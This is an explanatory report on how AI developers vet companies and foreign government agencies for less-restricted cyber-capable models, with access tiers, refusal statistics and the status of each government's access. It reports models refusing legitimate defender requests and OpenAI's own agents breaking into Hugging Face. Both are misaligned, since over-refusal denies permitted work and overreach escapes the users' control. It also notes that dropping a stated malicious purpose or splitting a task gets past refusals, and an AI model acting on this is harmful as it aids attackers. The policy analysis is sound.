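# Trusted access to cyber-capable AI models for foreign government defenders

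## What is trusted access, and why does it matter who receives it?

Trusted access is an arrangement in which an AI developer verifies a user's identity and then gives them a model that refuses fewer cybersecurity tasks than the public version. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic run such programs, which they built mainly for security firms, researchers and the makers of widely used software. In 2026 developers extended access to public bodies outside the United States, including ENISA (the European Union's cybersecurity agency), NATO's communications agency and several national cybersecurity agencies.

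An ordinary request, such as "find vulnerabilities in this code," shows why developers restrict the models and why they then make exceptions. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do something its makers did not intend. A zero-day is a flaw the maker has not yet had a chance to fix. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses a flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit that demonstrates the flaw without doing damage. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner commissions to learn how a real intruder would get in.

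A programmer who wants to patch her own product may ask an AI model to find vulnerabilities in its code, and a thief who has stolen a copy of that code may ask the same thing. A good answer to either would identify the faulty line, the input that triggers the fault, and the consequence. Security specialists call this kind of work dual-use. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of its program, uses almost the same request as its example of the problem.

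Defenders and attackers can still need the same help after a model has found a flaw. A maintainer often wants a proof of concept before she will believe a report, and a penetration tester needs exploits that work. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) graded a series of requests about one private codebase by how much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied. Scanning the code for syntax errors contributes nothing, and scanning it for the flaws on a standard list of common web weaknesses contributes a little. Writing exploits for those flaws as well does a large part of the work. If the model is also told to find targets with Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and run the exploits against them, it carries out the attack itself. Nobody patching her own code needs to search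 the internet for strangers who run it, so that last request is easy to refuse, but the requests to scan for weaknesses and write exploits are difficult to decide.

Defenders and attackers can both use the vulnerabilities an AI model finds. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers patched it, but anyone else who had the finding before the patch could have used it to crash firewalls.

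### Refusals, classifiers and the defenders they stop

Developers restrict such work mainly through training and monitoring. To train the model, a company writes a policy on what it should and should not help with, collects or generates example requests with the right response to each, and trains the model on them until it declines forbidden requests. To monitor use, the company runs classifiers, separate automated systems that scan traffic for signs of misuse and then flag the account or block the answer. OpenAI described both measures for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model it released alongside its program, and acknowledged that they might get in the way of developers and security professionals while it was still calibrating them.

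*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models refuse legitimate requests from cyber defenders. It used 2,390 such requests, which students had typed during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague, evasive answers as well as flat refusals. The refusal rate was 34.3% for analyzing malware, 43.8% for hardening systems (closing off the ways in before an attacker finds them), and zero for reading logs.

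The students could not avoid refusals by saying they were authorized. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorization (such as "I'm on the blue team", the defending side) and 11.6% of the others. That comparison alone is weak evidence, since people may mention authorization mostly when they ask for something sensitive. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the statement and asked for the same tasks again, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself caused some of the refusals. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

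Models can also err by helping attackers. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests that differed only in their opening words, which in one case declared a malicious purpose. Both requests asked the model to search a company's cloud storage for files likely to hold passwords or keys, download them, and erase the activity logs. All three models refused the request that declared a malicious purpose and complied with the other, so an attacker can get help by not stating the purpose.

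### Judging the user as well as the request

Anyone can type a statement of purpose into a chat, so it is poor evidence of what they intend. Under trusted access, the developer checks the person or organization beforehand and attaches the result to the account. The model can then answer a request from one account and refuse the same request from another. Approval doesn't cover every request. OpenAI holds its trusted users to its usage policies and says the program should still prevent data theft, the creation or deployment of malware, and destructive or unauthorized testing.

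A rival view is that developers should get better at judging requests and ignore the user's purpose. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, score each request on five properties: how much of an attack the answer would perform, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer supplies, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Scoring would remove the inconsistency over opening words, and developers need some such scale in any case, but it cannot distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal who wants the same exploit. Linder and colleagues also concede that scoring requests one at a time misses an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. Verification helps a little, since the developer at least knows whose requests to consider together.

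Policy researchers proposed sorting users before the programs existed. In a 2025 paper, they argued for "differential access", in which developers shape who can use a cyber-capable model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They objected that developers usually decided what to release by looking at how criminals might abuse a capability, without working out which defenders could use it safely. They proposed three approaches, which get stricter as the model gets more capable.

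- **Promote Access** suits models with modest capabilities. The developer opens the model to everyone, or goes further and pushes it toward defenders with early access, credits or other incentives. The price is that the developer has little oversight of what people do with it.
- **Manage Access** suits the middle of the range, and today's access tiers resemble it most. In the researchers' illustration, makers of operating systems and large security vendors get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller vendors and independent researchers can have it write a proof of concept, but not a plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary restricted version. Vetting and monitoring all these users costs money and slows legitimate defenders down.
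- **Deny by Default** is for models that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Only a few defenders get in, after rigorous vetting and under continuous monitoring. In its most extreme form only the developer and governments have access. One variant has the model's owner, possibly a government, keep it almost entirely to itself and run test attacks on behalf of organizations that never touch it.

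Even under Deny by Default, the researchers want some defenders to have the model, because one developer's refusal does not keep the capability from a determined adversary. The adversary can use an open-weight model (one that anyone may download and run, beyond the developer's control) that is slightly behind the best, steal a better one, or build its own. If defenders have had no access in the meantime, they will be unprepared for the new attacks, a gap the researchers call an offensive overhang.

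Later measurements support the premise. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, compared open-weight models with the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. In July 2026 it reported that one open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If that holds, restricting access to the leading models delays the spread of similar capabilities by a matter of months, and the case for trusted access depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in that time.

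### What the restricted models can do

By late 2026 these models could carry out whole intrusions in test conditions. AISI measures this on cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into without human help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. A newer version of the same model did better within weeks, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) covers a harder network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168. The run counts for Zero Energy in the table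 come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* in the Hindustan Times.

| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small, weakly defended company) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (includes industrial control systems) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
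| Zero Energy (hardened company, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is called the hardest range, but it was easier to attack than that suggests. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that no security staff were watching the network and that a router error let the models reach internal services from the start. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation done with OpenAI on real systems, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges,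 up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none at the top difficulty level.

AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy. A member of the public who asks the same model to do the same thing should run into refusals and classifiers. Trusted access removes part of that barrier for recipients, so the AISI results are a rough guide to the capabilities a developer is deciding whether to provide. OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" cyber level of its own safety framework, partly because the model built a chain of exploits that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

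A developer can learn a good deal about what a company will do by checking that it is genuine, because a registered security firm that breaks into strangers' networks commits a crime and stands to lose its clients. The developer learns much less from the same check on a state. The 2025 researchers rank defenders by how securely they can use a model and by how much depends on them, and a national cyber agency may well score high on both. They also name government security agencies among the priority users for threat intelligence. Neither measure covers whether the same government attacks other people's networks, and some agencies share an organization or a chain of command with units that do so legally under their own country's law. Such an agency could answer every question on the application truthfully, receive the model, use it to find a zero-day and pass the flaw to the colleagues who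 conduct attacks. It is unclear what a developer would have to know about a government to rule that out, or whether it could find out.

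## How do developers vet companies and researchers today?

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 as a pilot with two ways to join. Individuals went through an automated identity check, after which OpenAI's safeguards interrupted their security work less often. Organizations that needed a more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only program with limited places. OpenAI also offered $10 million in credits, mainly to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

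In April OpenAI added access tiers, so that users who prove more about themselves get a more permissive model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reported thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in the program. The highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to carry out security tasks the standard version refuses. It could also do binary reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. Analysts need this to study malware, which seldom comes with source code, and to look for flaws in software that others wrote. OpenAI gave the model first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

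### The three levels of May 2026

With its next model OpenAI published a fuller scheme. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels.

| Level | Who gets it | What OpenAI verifies | What the model helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (default) | General users | Nothing specific to security work | Ordinary office work and programming |
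| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Defenders working on systems they are authorized to work on | The identity of the person or organization | Reviewing code, sorting reported flaws by urgency, analyzing malware, writing rules that detect attacks, checking patches |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber (limited preview) | Defenders responsible for critical infrastructure | Stronger verification, with extra controls on the account | Authorized penetration tests and red teaming (simulated attacks), and confirming in a controlled setting that an exploit works |

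OpenAI still blocks vetted users from credential theft, stealth, persistence (keeping a foothold in a machine after breaking in), malware deployment, and attacks on third parties' systems. This list covers the whole program, and OpenAI gives no separate one for GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly refuses fewer requests than GPT-5.5 and is not meant to be much better at hacking. The company advised most defenders to start with the middle access level.

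OpenAI illustrated the levels with a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. React's developers had disclosed the flaw in December 2025. The first request was for a working proof of concept and a document explaining it. With default GPT-5.5, the user either saw a warning about possible cybersecurity risk and an invitation to apply for trusted access, or was refused the exploit and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions, rules for searching logs, and a write-up without the attack. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the proof of concept, a vulnerable server to try it on, and notes on fixing the flaw.

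The second request was to try the exploit by running a harmless command on a live machine at a given web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, and offered to help the user check their own systems without an exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack, ran it against a vulnerable test service, broke in and reported the output of the command.

The middle level of access will help a defender build an exploit but not aim it at a live system. The published exchange with GPT-5.5-Cyber includes no check of who owns the address. OpenAI addresses that question beforehand by vetting the account and limiting the user to authorized targets. The model would do little at that point to stop a dishonest user who had passed the vetting.

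### Blue, Red and the terms for GPT-6 Astra

In August OpenAI replaced the May levels with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, named after the defending and attacking sides in a security exercise. Daybreak is the brand for all of OpenAI's cybersecurity products, and Trusted Access for Cyber is now the access program within it. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

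Blue removes the classifier blocks on general-purpose models, but the models still refuse what OpenAI trained them to refuse. Red gives access to models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured the difference on advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and tier | Advanced requests completed |
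|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI wrote the test, which measures only how often a model complies with requests. Still, the gap is so wide that Blue and Red hardly belong on the same scale. Blue users get fewer interruptions in everyday defensive work but almost no additional help with offensive tasks.

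One of OpenAI's examples shows how much its limits loosened in three months. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused to write a tool that gets past the prompts protecting a Mac's password store and decrypts the browser's cookies, the small files that can keep a user logged in, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Red teams write such tools because real intruders use them, but the request is close to the credential theft that OpenAI said in May its safeguards still blocked.

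Approval for Red mostly gives users permission, and adds less skill than one might expect. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be better at finding zero-days and building exploits, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some of OpenAI's tests. But it did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, and on a hard exploitation benchmark under the standard limits.

OpenAI tied its newer models more closely to Red. At first, Blue users got only the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical". By the end of November, OpenAI had loosened this slightly, so a Blue user can get reduced refusals on Astra if their organization also holds Red approval. GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red to be both approved and switched on for the request. GPT-6 Cyber, the most specialized model, needs its own approval on top of Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI says a few may have it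 as an exception. An independent researcher without that exception therefore gets GPT-6 Astra with the standard cyber safeguards.

### From the application form to the login

A company that wants access goes through several steps, which OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* lays out:

1. The company fills in an intake form. OpenAI may ask about its security capabilities, the defensive work it has in mind, and the account it will use.
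2. Persona, a separate company, emails the contact person to carry out a "Know Your Business" check. This is the corporate version of know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a supplier verifies who a customer is before serving it.
3. OpenAI runs its own review of whether the company is eligible and suitable, and decides on Blue, Red or both.
4. An administrator at the company turns access on for named groups of users or for a particular project. Everything is off by default, and in OpenAI's coding app users also have to flip a switch before making a request.

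Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and prove their identity. Governments have a separate application form.

In May OpenAI wrote that wider access would need more confidence about who is using a model, what systems they are targeting, and whether the work is authorized. Persona's check addresses the first. For the other two, OpenAI relies on the customer's legal attestation, its own monitoring, and approved-use scoping, which limits access to the tasks and systems the user has authority to work on. A company can honestly pass every identity check and still use the model on a network it has no right to test, which only the monitoring would catch.

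Anyone who steals an approved account gets its permissions without passing any check. Fake login pages can capture a password or a code sent by text message, so OpenAI decided to require phishing-resistant login, which such pages cannot copy, for individuals using its most permissive models from June 2026. Organizations could instead attest that their own login system had it. In August, OpenAI told all individual users to get a hardware security key, a small physical device whose secret cannot leave it. Those who already had access had until October 1. Users who later drop the protection can lose approval and have to verify again, with no guarantee of regaining access. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default also accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

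Monitoring requires the developer to see what users do, which is a problem for customers who want secrecy. Many large companies use zero data retention, meaning the developer keeps no record of their prompts or the model's answers. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on such "no-visibility uses". Customers approved for trusted access must arrange zero data retention separately. Projects that use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention generally also need a further arrangement, which OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

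Third-party platforms raise a similar difficulty. Many companies use AI models through a cloud provider or inside another firm's software, and in April OpenAI said it may see less of the user, the environment and the purpose in those cases. OpenAI initially kept its cyber models off such platforms, but by August 11 its *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) had announced that Blue and Red were available on Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. Customers there still need OpenAI's approval.

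### Security vendors as intermediaries

Ordinary trusted access is for internal work, and customers may not resell it or build it into a product. Because most organizations buy their security from a vendor, OpenAI opened a separate route in June, the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), vendors in the program could use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in what they sell. CyberScoop counted 16 major vendors in the program in August. It is now called the Daybreak Defense Network.

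Vendors in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* can either build the model into a product that runs a bounded task and shows the customer selected results, or have their own trained staff operate the model and hand over the outcome. Either way, the customer benefits without having an account on a permissive model. This spreads the defensive benefit much faster than OpenAI could by vetting every hospital and water company itself, but OpenAI is further from the systems the model is working on and depends on the vendor to know its clients.

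### Project Glasswing and the harm an attack would do

Anthropic limited access to a short list of organizations when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, large companies such as Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase, along with the Linux Foundation, used the model to search their own systems for flaws. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision the same month to open its tiers to anyone willing to go through verification.

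In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose them based on the damage that would follow if an attacker got into their code. This criterion is close to the 2025 proposal to rank defenders by how much depends on them. For most partners, Anthropic estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group covers power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many members are vendors or nonprofits whose code other organizations rely on, including governments. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because the announcement does not name the new members or explain how Anthropic calculated it.

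The 100 million figure identifies organizations that most need a good defensive tool. It doesn't show whether they can keep the tool safe, and a power company with outdated systems might score very high on it. Each new member must separately meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model, but the announcement does not list them.

Anthropic kept the program small because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. It thought the restriction would soon lose its effect because many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools, far more than anyone can choose by hand.

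### The Cyber Verification Program

Anyone outside Glasswing can apply to Anthropic's second program, the Cyber Verification Program. It began as a single level of access that reduced interruptions on the Opus and Sonnet models, which are on general sale, and it excluded the Mythos models. In October 2026 Anthropic divided the program into three tiers and added its Mythos models to all of them, starting with Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members move to the highest tier. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as it stood in early December.

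| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Evidence | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Proof that the applicant does this kind of testing | Authority to test such systems, and what the tier below does not allow |
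| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

No tier permits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Anthropic's evidence requirements for Red Team Access are unusually specific. A penetration-testing firm needs one item from a short list, such as an accreditation, full membership in the international forum of incident-response teams, or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm with none of these can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two certified testers and can show a redacted report or a client reference. A company's internal red team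 must prove that the company runs a serious security program, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show certifications, published work or a redacted test report. Anthropic asks a government red team for the same things except proof of a security program.

This evidence takes effort to fake, because Anthropic can check it independently with registries, certifiers and past clients. But it is mostly evidence of competence. A certificate shows that a tester can break into systems, and a client reference shows that someone once paid them to do so legitimately. For future work, Anthropic relies on the applicant's own confirmation that each test is authorized.

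Anthropic also takes applicants' word on security controls. Organizations attest that they replace API keys (strings of characters that let software use the model without a login) at least every seven days. For the upper tiers, they also attest that they use company-controlled devices and run background checks on staff. Anthropic enforces some controls itself. Customers in the two upper tiers have to switch API keys off, and any that exceed their limit of approved users lose access everywhere until they are back within the limit.

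Like OpenAI, Anthropic needs to see what customers do. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* sets a default of 30 days' data retention for safety monitoring. An organization that already has an exemption can use the program with zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic is also preparing a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and runs automated monitoring there. Anthropic normally requires that a person can review automated warnings. Amazon Bedrock does not yet support such review, so for now the program is open there only to customers with a retention exemption, even though Anthropic sees the least of their use.

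Anthropic requires vendors to get separate approval for each service they sell. It accepts applications for services in which the vendor's staff operate the model and for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

Anthropic states that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which it sells more widely with safeguards that block or limit dangerous work. Vetted customers therefore get the same model with fewer restrictions. Vetting is only as effective as the safeguards on the public version, because someone who got around them would have much the same capability without applying.

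### Invitation or published criteria

OpenAI has argued against picking defenders by hand. In April it wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that access should rest on clear, objective criteria such as strong know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which it hoped to automate over time. In June it added that frontier defensive capabilities should not be in the hands of a few. The case for this is practical as well as moral, because an invitation list favors organizations the developer already knows and can easily miss a small hospital supplier or a volunteer who maintains an obscure but essential piece of code.

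Anthropic based its early approach on how dangerous the model was. If admitting one wrong organization could give a criminal thousands of unpatched flaws, it makes sense to admit only a few, each with a great deal to lose. A well-funded front company can probably pass an automated identity check. A developer that selects by invitation knows more about each recipient, but most defenders have to wait for access.

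The two companies' vetting became more similar over the year. Anthropic moved from a group of about 50 partners to an application process with published evidence requirements. OpenAI kept open applications for Blue and added separate approvals for Red and then GPT-6 Cyber. Some of OpenAI's criteria are also subjective. Besides identity and intended use, it weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which an identity check can't measure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the outcome as a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools.

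The companies seem to differ more on customers who work for the state. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* quotes OpenAI's September figure of 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, which OpenAI says include defense organizations and law enforcement agencies. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons an applicant might not be approved. One was that its work primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because the risk that somebody passes on or repurposes the capability is higher there. Others were the applicant's legal environment, the risk of diversion, and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to give access. The December version omits this list, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still applies it in the same form.

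### Where the gate has failed, and what nobody publishes

OpenAI reports on a support page that it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners had to apply again. This suggests that some people had been given models that refuse fewer requests without a valid check. The page does not include the number of accounts, how long they had access or whether anyone misused it. The damage was probably smaller than it would have been with Red, because models in the lower Blue tier still refuse most advanced requests.

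Vetting users also does not prevent a model from going beyond its instructions. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment (the model pursuing something its user did not ask for) as well as from misuse. Its own agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face the month before, though OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved. It urged Daybreak customers to run the models in isolated environments without access to sensitive systems or the open internet, and to use a mode in which an automated reviewer checks risky actions before they happen. Most of these measures are only recommendations, so even a fully vetted customer can ignore them.

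OpenAI and Anthropic withhold much of what outsiders would need to judge their vetting. OpenAI lists the factors it considers but not how it weighs them, and its support staff cannot tell rejected applicants which checks led to the decision. It says Daybreak is unavailable in some regions but does not name them. Anthropic publishes more about the evidence it requires, but it warns that meeting the requirements does not guarantee approval, and it does not explain what it and the US government look for in their joint reviews. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither company's program pages give the number of applicants rejected or customers removed for misuse, so outsiders cannot tell how selective a two-day review is.

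## Which governments outside the United States have been given access, and on what terms?

OpenAI provides its cyber models to at least six public bodies outside the United States. They are NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs the alliance's networks; ENISA; Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation; and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland. Anthropic has given ENISA its Mythos 5 model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had a different kind of access, testing models from both companies to measure how dangerous they are.

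Most of these entries come from OpenAI, which in late 2026 published a list of the government bodies it works with. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA is testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*.

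The evidence for other entries is weaker. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* cites an Axios report that Britain's intelligence services could use Mythos Preview through AISI. The Free Press Journal cites a Financial Times report that NATO had joined Project Glasswing. *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026) describes an offer to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act for the most advanced models.

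| Body | Function | Model | Stated purpose | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing institute | Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and others | Measuring the models' ability to attack networks | From April 2026 | Confirmed: AISI's published results |
| UK intelligence services | Intelligence | Claude Mythos Preview | None given | April 2026 | Reported: The Decoder, citing Axios |
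| EU AI Office | Regulator | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | Monitoring the model's deployment | Offer, May 2026 | Offer confirmed by OpenAI, use unconfirmed: Newman and Figueiredo |
| NATO (no agency named) | Military alliance | Claude Mythos Preview | None given | June 2026 | Reported: The Free Press Journal, citing the Financial Times |
| ENISA | Civil cyber defense | Claude Mythos 5 | Testing, with use limited to defense | September 2026 | Confirmed by the Commission: Business Standard |
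| ENISA | Civil cyber defense | OpenAI's cyber models; also GPT-6 Astra | Finding flaws in software that EU institutions use | Astra in September 2026 | Confirmed: OpenAI; Commission, in Punto Informatico |
| NATO's NCIA | Runs a military alliance's networks | OpenAI's "advanced cybersecurity models" | Protecting allied networks | Public by mid-November 2026 | Confirmed: OpenAI |
| France's ANSSI | National cyber agency | OpenAI's cyber models | Authorized security work | By late 2026 | Confirmed: OpenAI |
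| Germany (agency not named) | National cyber agency | OpenAI's cyber models | Authorized security work | By late 2026 | Confirmed: OpenAI |
| Poland (CERT Polska is a known user) | National cyber agency | OpenAI's cyber models | Authorized security work | By late 2026 | Confirmed: OpenAI |
| Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation | Civil ministry | OpenAI's Daybreak | Defending civilian infrastructure | By late 2026 | Confirmed: OpenAI |

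An organization can be on a partner list for months without having the model. The Financial Times named ENISA as a Glasswing partner in June, but ENISA did not start testing a Mythos model until about September. The report about NATO comes from the same article, so NATO may have been invited but not yet had access at the time.

### The Commission's talks with Anthropic

Nearly all the organizations that received Mythos Preview in April were American. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states demanded access after learning that the model had found flaws in software that European banks and governments use. By mid-May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times, but according to Cyber Daily they had not yet discussed access. KFGO quoted Regnier, who spoke of "good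 exchanges" and declined to speculate about whether access would follow.

LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic turned down an invitation in early May to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because it came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a parliamentary committee on May 6 that her office had held talks with Anthropic but had not obtained the model. That month, 30 members of the Parliament called for ENISA to test such models.

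People disagreed about how much Europe was losing by not having Mythos. The Next Web argued that European agencies could not check whether their own systems were affected each day they went without the findings. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told lawmakers that companies were already fixing their flaws with less sophisticated models, and that going without Mythos was no "doomsday". AISI's tests give him some support, since GPT-5.5 broke into the smaller simulated company as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did. European users also benefit when a Glasswing partner finds a flaw and the maker patches it. But European agencies could not point the model at software of their own choosing, and could not count on anyone else to do so for them.

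### OpenAI's EU Cyber Action Plan

OpenAI launched its EU Cyber Action Plan in early May, before the Commission had obtained anything from Anthropic. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who heads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and member states to offer access. He said the aim was to make sure Europe's institutions, utilities and important infrastructure were "properly defended". Quartz (2026) lists the intended recipients as businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office.

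The plan offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, not a special model for governments. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7 as a limited preview for vetted security teams. Regnier publicly contrasted the two companies, saying OpenAI had come forward with an offer while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage.

At the end of April, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) said the company would extend trusted access over time by working with "trusted democratic allies and partners", but it did not define the phrase or name any countries. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on July 31, said the company had worked with EU and national cyber agencies since the launch, but it still did not identify the national ones. The list from late 2026 names ANSSI and the German and Polish recipients.

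NATO's access became public in mid-November, when Defense One published *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). OpenAI says it works with the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) to provide its models to NATO's core institutions, and that it also supported the alliance-linked exercise Crossed Swords. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a month, counting both input and output. That is far more than a handful of analysts would use by typing questions, so NATO has probably run automated tools on a large scale. The figure is a poor guide to how much software those tools examined, because an AI agent working through a long task sends much of the same material to the model again at every step.

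### ENISA's invitation and the wait that followed

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on May 29, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Glasswing. The Romanian news site Gândul, citing CNBC, reported that the US administration had also taken part in the negotiations.

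ENISA's spokesperson said of access to Mythos, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed," although headlines at the start of June announced that the EU was getting the model. In Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a person close to the talks said the priority was a framework to guarantee secure access on the European side. Digital Watch reported that the EU had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards before ENISA could start. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* described both the conditions and the timing as open.

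Neither side disclosed what they disagreed about. The Next Web speculated that the issues were control over data, whether ENISA could share findings with member states, and which systems it could test. Sharing would matter a great deal to national agencies, because each member state would need its own agreement with Anthropic if ENISA could not pass on its findings.

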